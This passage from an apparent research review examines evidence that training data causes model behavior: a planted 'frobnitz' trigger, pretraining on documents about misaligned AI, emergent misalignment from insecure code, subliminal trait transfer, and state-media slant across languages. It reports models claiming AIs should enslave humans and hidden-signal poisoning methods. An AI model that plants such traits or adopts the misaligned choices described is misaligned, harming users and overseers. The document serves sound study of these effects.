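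Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this second use with a set of tools called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal first used ten supervised examples to teach the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Some answers containing "QZXBT" then earned a bonus during the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, and Nautiyal tested whether attribution could find them.

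In an earlier version of the experiment, Nautiyal retrained the model without these answers. This lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three training runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

The attribution methods found the bonus answers at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking by gradient size alone, without any information about "QZXBT", worked about as well. The model learned by comparing four answers to the same prompt, so it learned nothing when all four got the same reward. The bonus made rewards differ within a group, which produced larger gradients, so the methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something. Among answers from the early period, none of the methods did meaningfully better than chance, partly because BehaviorTrace recorded only one gradient for all the answers in a step.

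Nautiyal then calculated a gradient for each answer separately. The gradient methods identified "QZXBT" answers no better than a simple measure of how predictable each answer was to the model. After Nautiyal corrected for predictability, the results were unstable. For one model, the AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526 with a fresh set of answers from the same model.

Results for single tokens were more promising. The gradient for "QZXBT" pointed in a consistent direction in all three training runs, though averaging over a whole answer obscured this. This may not help with sycophancy, which no single word identifies. The experiment shows that a result from a single run is unreliable, but it covers only one small model and one artificial habit, so it can't show that attribution always fails in reinforcement learning.

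Nautiyal's training logs didn't keep the text of the answers, so the tests on separate answers had to use newly generated ones. Outsiders studying a commercial model would have even less information, because they have neither the logs nor the rewards.

### A checklist for attribution claims

- **Intervention:** Did anyone change the data in the way that the claim describes and train again?
- **Model and data:** Did the test use the model in question and its actual training data, or substitutes for them?
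- **Random control:** Did removing the same amount of random data have a smaller effect?
- **Simple baselines:** Does the method beat a keyword search, a harmfulness classifier and a ranking by gradient size?
- **Repetition:** Does the result hold across several training runs and fresh samples of answers?
- **Choice of method:** Did the evaluator choose the method and the concept before seeing which documents came out on top?
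- **Spread-out causes:** If removing the top-ranked examples did nothing, did anyone test a change to the whole dataset, such as using a different model to write the answers?

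## Training models with and without the suspected data

A controlled training experiment starts from the suspected text, whereas attribution methods start from an output and look for the documents that influenced it. Researchers train two or more models on data that differs only in that text, then compare the models' behavior. Outsiders have to use a proxy model, so a good experiment can support the claim that the text can produce a behavior, but it can't show that the same text caused the behavior in a closed model.

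### Designing the experiment

1. Write a rule for which documents count as suspected text, and choose the measure of behavior before training anything.
2. Build versions of the corpus that differ only in that text.
3. Train a model on each version, with the same size, settings and number of tokens.
4. Repeat the training with other random seeds.
5. Give every model identical post-training.
6. Test the models before and after post-training, including on questions that the added text doesn't cover.
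7. Compare the gap between versions with the gap between seeds.

In step 2, researchers have to replace any text they remove. Tice and colleagues did this by repeating other documents from the corpus. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, instead left harmful documents in place but masked the loss on them, so the model processed them without learning to predict them. Masking keeps the data in the same order, but the model learns from 5.5% fewer tokens. With either method, training another model with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed or masked would show how much of the effect comes from losing data.

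If a model shows the behavior after training on a corpus that is 1% suspected text, the result supports the claim that such text can cause the behavior at that proportion. The developer's corpus might contain only 0.01%, so testing several proportions is better than testing one.

The number of seeds depends on how large an effect the researchers expect. For the gap between two versions to be twice its standard error:

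**runs per version ≈ 8 × (standard deviation between seeds ÷ gap)²**

Suppose the misbehavior rate has a standard deviation of 5 points between seeds. Distinguishing a 14-point gap between the two versions from seed noise then takes about one run per version, and a 6-point gap takes about six. But evaluators can't estimate the standard deviation from a single run, so they need a few repeats even when the gap is large.

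Repeating training runs is expensive. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one 6.9-billion-parameter model at 20,000 processor hours, or about $35,000. At that rate, training six models with the suspected data and six without it would cost about $420,000.

Training an existing model a little further is much cheaper, and an evaluator could do this with any suspected text, such as state media. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, while a version trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples, so a test that skipped post-training would have been misleading. The comparison also doesn't follow step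 3, because the first model was trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the second.

### Four models that differ in what they read about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether text about AI makes models misbehave. They trained four models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model had the unfiltered data, and another had data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had the unfiltered data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

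The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write the test questions from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In one question, a model has to design its successor, which it can make loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other AI models wrote thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so the researchers can use these to test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

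All four models then had the same post-training, with 2.15 million sample conversations and about 260,000 preference pairs. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

| Training data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
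| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions and persisted after post-training. The effect of filtering shrank after post-training from 14 points to 4 on the article questions, although it was about 10 points when the prompt began by telling the model that it was an AI assistant.

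The model with added documents about misaligned AI ended up with a lower rate than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read a lot about bad behavior may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Their experiments with timing complicate the picture:

| When the model read about misaligned AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
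|---|---|---|
| Never added | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout training | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
| Last 1 billion tokens only | 74% | 46% |

The last two models were trained on only about a tenth as many of these documents as the second, yet they misbehaved more both before and after post-training. Relative to the unfiltered model, such text lowered the final misbehavior rate by 8 points when it was present throughout training and raised it by about 10 points when it came late. A claim that text about evil AI makes assistants better or worse is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stage of training at which the text was used.

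These results also provide little evidence about science fiction specifically. The invented documents imitated research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots, and no model was trained on the fiction alone. Tice and colleagues did test positive fiction about AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents written around the test situations. Tice and colleagues suspect this is partly because most of a story is plot and scenery, and partly because the other documents resemble the test.

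### What else could explain the gaps

Every question has two options, so a model answering at random would choose the misaligned one 50% of the time. The rise from 45% to 51% is hard to interpret, because a decline in the model's ability to answer the questions would also move the rate toward 50%. The rates of 67% and 74% are much better evidence that the documents can cause misaligned choices, since random answers wouldn't produce them.

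Guessing could also inflate the 45% for the unfiltered model, which had the strongest tendency to favor an option based on its position in the list. If it picked the first option regardless of content on a fifth of the questions, it would choose the first option about 60% of the time, which is at the edge of the range for most of the prompts. It would score 50% on that fifth because the researchers asked each question in both orders. A rate of 31% on the other questions would then appear as 35% overall, so this bias might explain about 4 of the 14 points between the unfiltered and filtered models.

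Repetition could also explain part of the effect of filtering, because the researchers replaced the removed pages with repeats of other pages. They did not train a comparison model with a random 9.30% of the data removed instead.

The most serious gap is that the researchers trained each model only once. The error bars reflect only the wording of the questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another seed. One result does look like an accident of a particular run. The rate for the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI fell sharply early in midtraining, although such documents appeared just as often as before, and the researchers found no obvious error in their setup.

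A drop from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to come from the random seed, but the 6-point rise and the 4-point benefit that filtering still shows after post-training might. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford repeat runs and cite research suggesting that training is stable across seeds, though that research only partly supports them.

### How much models vary between seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which Tice and colleagues cite, covers ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, where training had briefly become unstable.

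Individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. Two models can therefore have the same overall score while answering many questions differently, so an evaluator should be wary of using training data to explain a model's response to a single scenario. Scores for gender bias also varied widely between seeds. The researchers attribute this to unreliable tests, but a test of misalignment could be just as unreliable.

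Changing both the data and the seed lets evaluators estimate how much of the variation comes from the data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained models on 25 pretraining corpora, with three pretraining seeds for each. They gave each of the 75 models the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and measured how often it failed. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. The 49% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. The corpora also differed in their sources, filtering and mixing, so the estimate doesn't show how much removing a single theme would matter.

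The results of fine-tuning also vary with the random seed. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds, then tested them for human-like errors of judgment. Some of these biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over the seeds gave a pattern of biases that closely matched that of the original models.

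Larger models may vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions grew apart during one phase of training and then slowly came back together, faster in larger models and never in the smallest. Commercial models' next-token predictions might therefore depend less on the seed than these experiments suggest, but how likely the models are to blackmail someone could still vary between seeds.

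### The same text, early or late

Minder and colleagues trained their early and late models on exactly the same tokens, which makes their test of timing cleaner than Tice and colleagues' test. An AI model added short first-person comments to about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, judging each document by a written set of values called a constitution. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. Other models were trained on ordinary or filtered data without comments, and all the models had the same post-training.

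The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas that the comments had not covered. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated the results of a trial for a life-saving drug, and it can report the fraud or hide it to keep the drug available. The model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model given them late. Neither adding the comments late nor filtering out harmful documents improved on ordinary training.

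This partly agrees with the results of Tice and colleagues. After post-training, their model trained throughout on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 13% of the time, compared with 24% for the model trained on such documents only in midtraining. But the first model was also trained on ten times as many of these documents.

When a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 100 billion tokens, the early comments lowered the rate of risky choices by only about 2 points compared with ordinary training. With the larger model and corpus, the difference was 18 points. An outsider who finds no effect in a small proxy model therefore has only weak evidence about a commercial one, since the effect can appear at a larger scale. However, Minder and colleagues used one seed at each scale, so some of the increase from 2 to 18 points could be due to chance.

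The benefit on the dilemmas also depended on the style of the post-training data, appearing only when the sample conversations contained the same kind of first-person reflection as the comments. If the conversations had given ordinary answers to the same prompts, an evaluator would have concluded that the comments did little for this behavior. The measured effect of pretraining data therefore always depends on the kind of post-training that follows, and outsiders rarely know what kind a commercial model had.

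In another experiment, the researchers deleted every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then prompted the models in ways that would normally bring it up. The model pretrained on the comments still cited articles removed this way, on average 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited them. This is good evidence that the citations came from pretraining, and someone with an open model and its post-training data could use the same method to study other behaviors.

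Pretraining data can also affect how a model responds to bad data later. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with an artificial language in which every task has two possible answers, one of which they labeled "misaligned". They took these steps:

1. Pretrain small models on data in which misaligned answers make up between 32.5% and 100% of the total.
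2. Train every model to give the aligned answers.
3. Fine-tune it to give misaligned answers to one task in one subject area.
4. Measure how far the misaligned answers spread to other areas.

As the share of misaligned answers in pretraining increased, the spread rose from about 7% to 15% for the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% for the easiest. So pretraining and fine-tuning can jointly cause a behavior, and how much pretraining contributes depends on the task. However, neither answer in this language is harmful, so the experiment shows only that such an interaction is possible.

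### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

Training data can cause behavior that doesn't resemble it, so people who look for the cause in similar text, as they often do, can miss it. One example is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow from narrow fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time, but its output also included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

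A search of the fine-tuning data for hostile AI or Nazis would find nothing. An evaluator who saw only the model's answers about enslaving humans would very likely blame science fiction.

In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers. If they're right, an evaluator who found all the insecure code in a dataset still couldn't tell from that alone whether the dataset would cause the misbehavior.

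Emergent misalignment doesn't require post-training, since a base model also gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. Base models trained this way answer everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, which made some answers hard to classify. The ideas in the misaligned answers presumably come from pretraining, so fiction may still be one of several causes. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining, but this didn't work.

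The effect doesn't appear in every model or every run. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the comparison between secure and insecure code on a range of open models, with two seeds per model. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a clear effect with both seeds, three other models did so with only one, and several smaller models showed no effect.

Failing to find the effect can also mean that the test used the wrong prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen in a developer's data. They tested the models with and without an instruction to format answers as a piece of Python code:

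| Model, with 20% insecure code | Ordinary questions | Questions with the code format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Under 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% misaligned |
| GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |

The same pattern appeared with recipes. When 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes containing poison and the rest were harmless, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

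GPT-4.1 also misbehaved after training on the code that users had requested for teaching, as long as the test prompts resembled the training prompts. This weakens the earlier control, because that data was less harmless than it had seemed. Evaluators should therefore include both questions that resemble the suspected text in style or subject and questions unrelated to it. If the behavior appears only on the similar questions, that is a useful clue to its source.

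### Traits that pass through unrelated text

With insecure code, a careful reader could at least see that something was wrong with the training data. In subliminal learning, there is nothing to see. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, demonstrated it in four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, through a system prompt or fine-tuning.
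2. Have the teacher write something unrelated, such as sequences of numbers.
3. Remove anything in the wrong format or with a possible link to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a "student" on the rest, starting from the same model that the teacher came from, and test it for the trait.

They also used teachers that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. For these, they removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

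| Teacher's trait | Text the student trained on | Students with the trait | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers owls | Numbers | Over 60% of answers name owls | 12% before training |
| Misaligned | Filtered numbers | About 10% of answers misaligned | About a tenth of that with normal teachers |
| Misaligned | Filtered solutions to math problems | About 8% of answers misaligned | Under 1% with normal teachers |

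The figures are averages over five training runs, so they are less likely than most results in this area to depend on one random seed. A model given the same text only in its prompt did not acquire the trait, so the student model did not get it by decoding a message hidden in the text.

It also passed reliably only between models that started from the same parameters. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but most other pairs could not. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. If the teacher has taken one small training step from the shared starting point, and the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's output on any text at all, the two changes can't point in opposing directions:

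**(change in the student's parameters) · (change in the teacher's parameters) ≥ 0**

The student therefore gets slightly better at whatever the teacher learned, except in the rare case where the product is exactly zero. The proof covers only one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) doubt that the effect is as general as this suggests. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the "rank". When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves peaked at 50.4% with a rank of 32, up from 8.9% before training. The share was far lower at very small and very large ranks, and the effect disappeared when they trained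 all the parameters. The effect also nearly disappeared when they left out the system prompt that had been used during fine-tuning, with the share falling to 12.9%.

This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to explain a commercial model's behavior, because developers generally train all of a model's parameters. But Nief and colleagues mainly tested preferences for animals in small open models. They couldn't examine the GPT-4.1 experiments, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works. Later work by Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so it doesn't resolve the objection.

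Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's effect from the text's, which is impossible when the teacher writes all the text. They had one misaligned model write the answers and another supervise the student by supplying its own probabilities for each token. One model had learned to misbehave when tutoring people about medicine, and the other when summarizing text about sports. Students supervised by the medical model gave misaligned answers 52% to 53% of the time, whichever model had written the text. Those supervised by the sports model did so 13% to 16% of the time. Reading the text would therefore have been a poor way to predict how the student would behave.

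Subliminal learning is most plausible when a developer trains a new model on text from one of its earlier models and both started from the same parameters. It is unlikely to explain a habit that a model picked up from another company's chatbot, unless both models were built from the same open model. To investigate it, an outside evaluator needs to know which model wrote the training text, and searching the text for the trait won't reveal that. The training data summaries that EU law requires may help, because companies have to name the models that generated their data.

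## Carrying a result over to a commercial model

Outsiders can't retrain Claude or ChatGPT without the suspected text, so they have to infer its effect indirectly from results on an open model. If the text did shape a commercial model, it may have left a pattern in the model's answers that other causes would not. An evaluator can predict this pattern and then look for it with ordinary prompts.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *State media control influences large language models* to argue that governments that control the press have made commercial models more favorable to them, probably without meaning to. Five of their six studies concern China, and none needed a developer's help.

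### Turning a suspicion into a prediction

A model probably draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese than when it answers in English, partly because the two languages share few tokens. If Chinese state media has influenced a commercial model, the model should therefore be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. The gap should be small on subjects that the state doesn't try to control. Similar gaps should appear in the languages of other countries where the government controls the press.

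Other causes predict some of these results but not all of them:

| Possible cause | More favorable about China in Chinese? | Same gap on unrelated subjects? | Similar gaps where the press is less free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-controlled media in the training data | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generally warmer text in Chinese | Yes | Yes | No |
| Translation that softens criticism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patriotic text by ordinary writers | Yes | No | Perhaps |
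| Different post-training in each language | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

How much a result helps depends on how differently the two explanations predict it:

**odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of the result if the suspected data is the cause) ÷ (chance of the result if the rival is the cause)**

Suppose an evaluator thinks that state media and generally warmer Chinese text are equally likely explanations. Both predict warmer answers about China, so finding such answers leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The evaluator then finds no gap on unrelated subjects. If this result has an 80% chance under the state media explanation and a 10% chance under the rival, the odds rise to 8 to 1 in favor of state media. If a rival explanation predicts exactly the same pattern, the odds don't change, no matter how many prompts the evaluator runs.

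### Whether the models trained on state media

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the approximately 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus built from Common Crawl, for five-word sequences shared with these collections.

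About 3.1 million of these documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was much higher for documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for some keywords, while documents about soccer or the weather stayed close to the overall rate. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that barely qualified as matches. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%.

This result weakens the objection that state media is too small a part of the web to matter. Filtering out official sites would leave most of the matching documents in place, because only 12% came from a known government or news site. But most matching documents shared only some passages with state media, so a match doesn't mean that the state wrote the whole page. Official phrases also spread without anyone ordering a website to print them. The study doesn't establish whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained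 on these pages.

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorized text from state-coordinated media. They used a regression to pick 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and about 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web pages. They then gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

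The researchers tested whether official slogans were simply easy to guess by looking up how each phrase's opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state phrases had a single continuation in the sample, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. Many of the ordinary phrases that the models completed were standard website disclaimers, which helps explain why they were so predictable.

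The test for "memorized" was fairly loose, since it allowed a completion to differ from the original in almost 40% of its characters. About half of the matches remained when the limit was 20%. Longer passages provide better evidence. The researchers randomly chose three-sentence passages from articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, and the models completed the second half of 37 of them. Claude 3 Opus reproduced one with almost no errors.

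The developers therefore probably hadn't filtered out all this text. But as with any extraction test, the result doesn't show that the text affected the models' opinions, since a model could learn a slogan from people who quote it to mock it.

### What the text does to an open model

The third study tests capacity. Waight and colleagues chose Llama 2 13B because it had seen very little Chinese text. They trained copies of it further on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds:

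- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding those that resembled state-coordinated media

Each copy then had the same short post-training in English. GPT-4o compared its answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had only the post-training. After 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but Waight and colleagues report that unscripted state media had a smaller effect and general web text a smaller one still. The models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese as follows:

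| Further training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted articles | No, it has a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, it is a democratic country |

The matched articles make it hard to argue that any Chinese news about the same subjects would have had the same effect. But the effect of the general web pages is a problem for the researchers' argument, because it means Chinese text can shift a model's views of China even after recognizable state media has been removed. Censorship may explain this, since it removes criticism from ordinary websites too, but so might national pride, and the experiment can't tell which is responsible.

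The 80% figure also measures how often the answers became more favorable, not by how much, so a slight shift on nearly every question would produce a high figure. The answers about autocracy suggest a larger shift, and the scripted articles also had the largest effect when GPT-4o rated each answer separately instead of comparing it with another.

The effect on a commercial model is probably smaller. The scripted articles came at the end of Llama's training, when text tends to have more influence, as Tice and colleagues found with documents about misaligned AI. Commercial developers mix such text with the rest of their training data. The effect also shrank when Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and commercial assistants very likely get some post-training in Chinese. The error bars cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, although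 a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

The experiment also made the prediction about language more specific. Training on scripted articles in simplified Chinese had the largest effects on answers in languages that share its characters, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. The effect was smaller in Korean, which shares fewer tokens. This fits the idea that the text's influence depends partly on the tokens in the prompt.

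### Asking the same question in two languages

The fourth study looked for the language gap in commercial models. For the main test, Waight and colleagues took these steps:

1. Ask GPT-3.5 each question once in Chinese and once in English.
2. Translate each answer into the other language.
3. Show annotators both answers in the same language, without saying which one is a translation.
4. Ask which answer is more favorable to the country, leader or institution in the question.

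On 70 questions about China, the nine annotators chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. The difference between the two figures is the fingerprint:

**75.3% − 52.8% = 22.5 percentage points**

This comparison weakens two rival explanations from the table above, warmer Chinese text and softening through translation, because both should have affected the other countries too. The annotators might have noticed which answers were translations, but they could have done so for both groups of questions.

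However, the paper's supplement shows that the questions about other countries, which averaged 52.8%, tended to fall into two groups. In one, most annotators found the Chinese answer more favorable, and in the other, most found it less favorable. The control questions therefore show that language makes a difference outside China too, but the differences roughly cancel out in the average.

In a larger test with an AI model as the judge, several commercial models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This fits the state media explanation, since Chinese state media often defends other authoritarian governments. But this prediction is more complicated than a gap for China alone, and it is easier to accept after seeing the results.

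For questions about China, the AI judge preferred the Chinese answer 69% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. Larger models usually memorize more of their training data, so this order fits the state media explanation. But the companies probably trained these models on different data, so size may not be the reason for the differences.

Many of the researchers' questions were blunt, such as whether a particular leader is a dictator, so the fifth study used real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favorable in Chinese, so the gap does not come from the researchers' own wording. However, people had written these questions in Chinese, and the English translations may have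 lost some of the tone.

Using real questions doesn't help identify the cause. Patriotic writing by ordinary people and language-specific post-training could produce the same gap. So could a model that infers who is asking from the language and adjusts its answers to what that person probably wants to hear. An evaluator could easily test this last explanation by asking in English as someone who lives in Beijing, and in Chinese as someone who lives in Toronto. If the answers changed more with the stated city than with the language, the model would probably be adapting to its audience.

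### Comparing 37 countries

Something specific to Chinese might explain all these results, such as how developers post-train models in that language. For the sixth study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They asked two GPT and two Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both English and the local language. The less free a country's press was, the more often the models tended to answer more favorably in the local language than in English.

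A rival explanation now has to account for this whole trend, which a quirk of Chinese post-training can't do. But press freedom correlates with many other things. The six countries with the highest ratings are all in northern Europe, while the six with the lowest include Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Pakistan. Developers may put less effort into post-training in Tajik or Turkmen than in Swedish, and their models may be less likely to criticize anyone in a language they handle badly.

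To check for this, Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The trend generally disappeared, which is evidence against a general reluctance to criticize. This check can't rule out a tendency to be polite about the country where people speak the language. The trend was also much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which often avoid judging politicians.

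The trend held when the researchers used other measures of press freedom. It also held when they compared the local language with Spanish instead of English, so the trend doesn't depend on English answers being unusually critical of some governments. With Chinese as the comparison, it held for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet.

They also tried the method on vaccine schedules, where politeness can't explain the answers. They asked models in the main languages of 59 countries at what age a child should receive each dose of a vaccine. If official text in a language influences the models, they should give a country's own schedule more often when few people elsewhere speak its language. Waight and colleagues report that the results support this. But the influence of official text is clearly limited, because even where a country's recommendation differed from the American one, the models gave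 the American one between 51% and 69% of the time.

### How far the six studies support each other

The researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of the studies could definitively prove the claim by itself, but that together they make a compelling argument. This is inference to the best explanation, in which one cause that accounts for all the results is more credible than separate causes that each account for one.

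Combining studies adds more evidence if they have different weaknesses. Suppose three results each favor the training data over a rival explanation by 3 to 1. If they are independent, together they favor it by 27 to 1. But the last three studies all compare answers in different languages. If language-specific post-training is just as likely as state media to produce all three results, then even together they don't help distinguish the two explanations. The Llama experiment is stronger evidence against the post-training explanation because every copy had the same post-training, but it used a different model.

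The evidence is therefore strong that state-coordinated text was in the commercial models' training data and that such text can make a model more favorable to a government. It is weaker for the responsibility claim, which could mean two things:

- GPT-4o would be less favorable to China's government if OpenAI had removed the state-coordinated articles.
- GPT-4o would be less favorable if China's government had never controlled the press.

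The studies better support the broader claim about press control. General Chinese web text also shifted Llama's answers, so removing only the recognizable articles might leave much of the slant in place. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments can fully substitute for a commercial model that never trained on the products of state media control. They also point out that they measured only part of the state's influence. The match rate of 1.64% is therefore probably too low. The scripted articles they used to train Llama are also more tightly controlled than most text the state influences.

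The paper presents the Llama experiment as the reason for expecting a language gap in commercial models, but the researchers collected GPT-3.5's answers in November 2023, before they began training Llama in March 2024. The idea of a language gap was already in earlier research, so the prediction wasn't an afterthought. Still, a prediction is more convincing if researchers record it before they see the results, because they can't choose the comparison that happened to work. Waight and colleagues recorded their prediction in advance only for the test with human annotators.

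The commercial models in the original studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues have repeated the memorization test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the comparison of countries on the newest models available when the paper came out. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. The repeated tests make it unlikely that the findings are peculiar to a few old models, but they use the same designs as the original studies, so they don't rule out the alternative explanations those studies left open.

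*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) covers the study without criticizing its methods, and no published critique of them is known. A critic could usefully test the prediction about shared characters on commercial models. If tokens carry the influence, questions about China asked in Japanese should produce answers slightly more favorable to China than Japanese press coverage would suggest. Waight and colleagues asked about China in Japanese, but they used only about 14 questions per language, too few to detect a small difference.

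### Designing a fingerprint test

An evaluator could use the same approach for other kinds of suspected data. Four features make the results easier to interpret:

- **Dose-response:** More of the suspected text should have more effect. In an open model, the evaluator can test this directly by saving copies at several points, as Waight and colleagues did after every 6,400 documents. In a commercial model, the evaluator needs a substitute for the dose, such as press freedom.
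- **Specificity:** The effect should be strongest where the text is most relevant. A gap in one language and on one subject is better evidence than a general change in tone.
- **Control topics:** The evaluator should include questions that the rival would affect and the suspected data would not, and examine the individual results as well as the average.
- **Preregistration:** The evaluator should publish the prediction, the questions and the method of scoring before testing the commercial model.

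It also helps to run the test on a model where the answer is already clear. Waight and colleagues compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed under Chinese regulation. The AI judge rated DeepSeek's answers as more favorable to China on 99% of the questions, so the judge can at least detect a strong slant.

Failing to find a fingerprint doesn't rule out the suspected data as a cause. A developer could remove the language gap by having the model translate every question into English before answering, or by fine-tuning it to answer consistently across languages. Waight and colleagues note that this would hide the gap without removing the data's influence.

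### Fingerprints for other behaviors

The language test works because an evaluator can change the language of a prompt without changing the model, so the model serves as its own comparison. To test another behavior this way, an evaluator needs something they can vary in the prompt that is closely connected to the suspected data.

In a study of emergent misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues found that models fine-tuned partly on insecure code misbehaved far more often when a question asked for an answer formatted as code. An evaluator who suspected that a commercial model had trained on such code could ask it questions unrelated to code, with and without that format. Any unusual format might weaken a model's safety training, so the evaluator should also try formats such as recipes or legal contracts. If only the code format produced hostile answers, that would be reasonable evidence that something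 in the coding data was responsible, though it wouldn't show that the insecure code was the cause.

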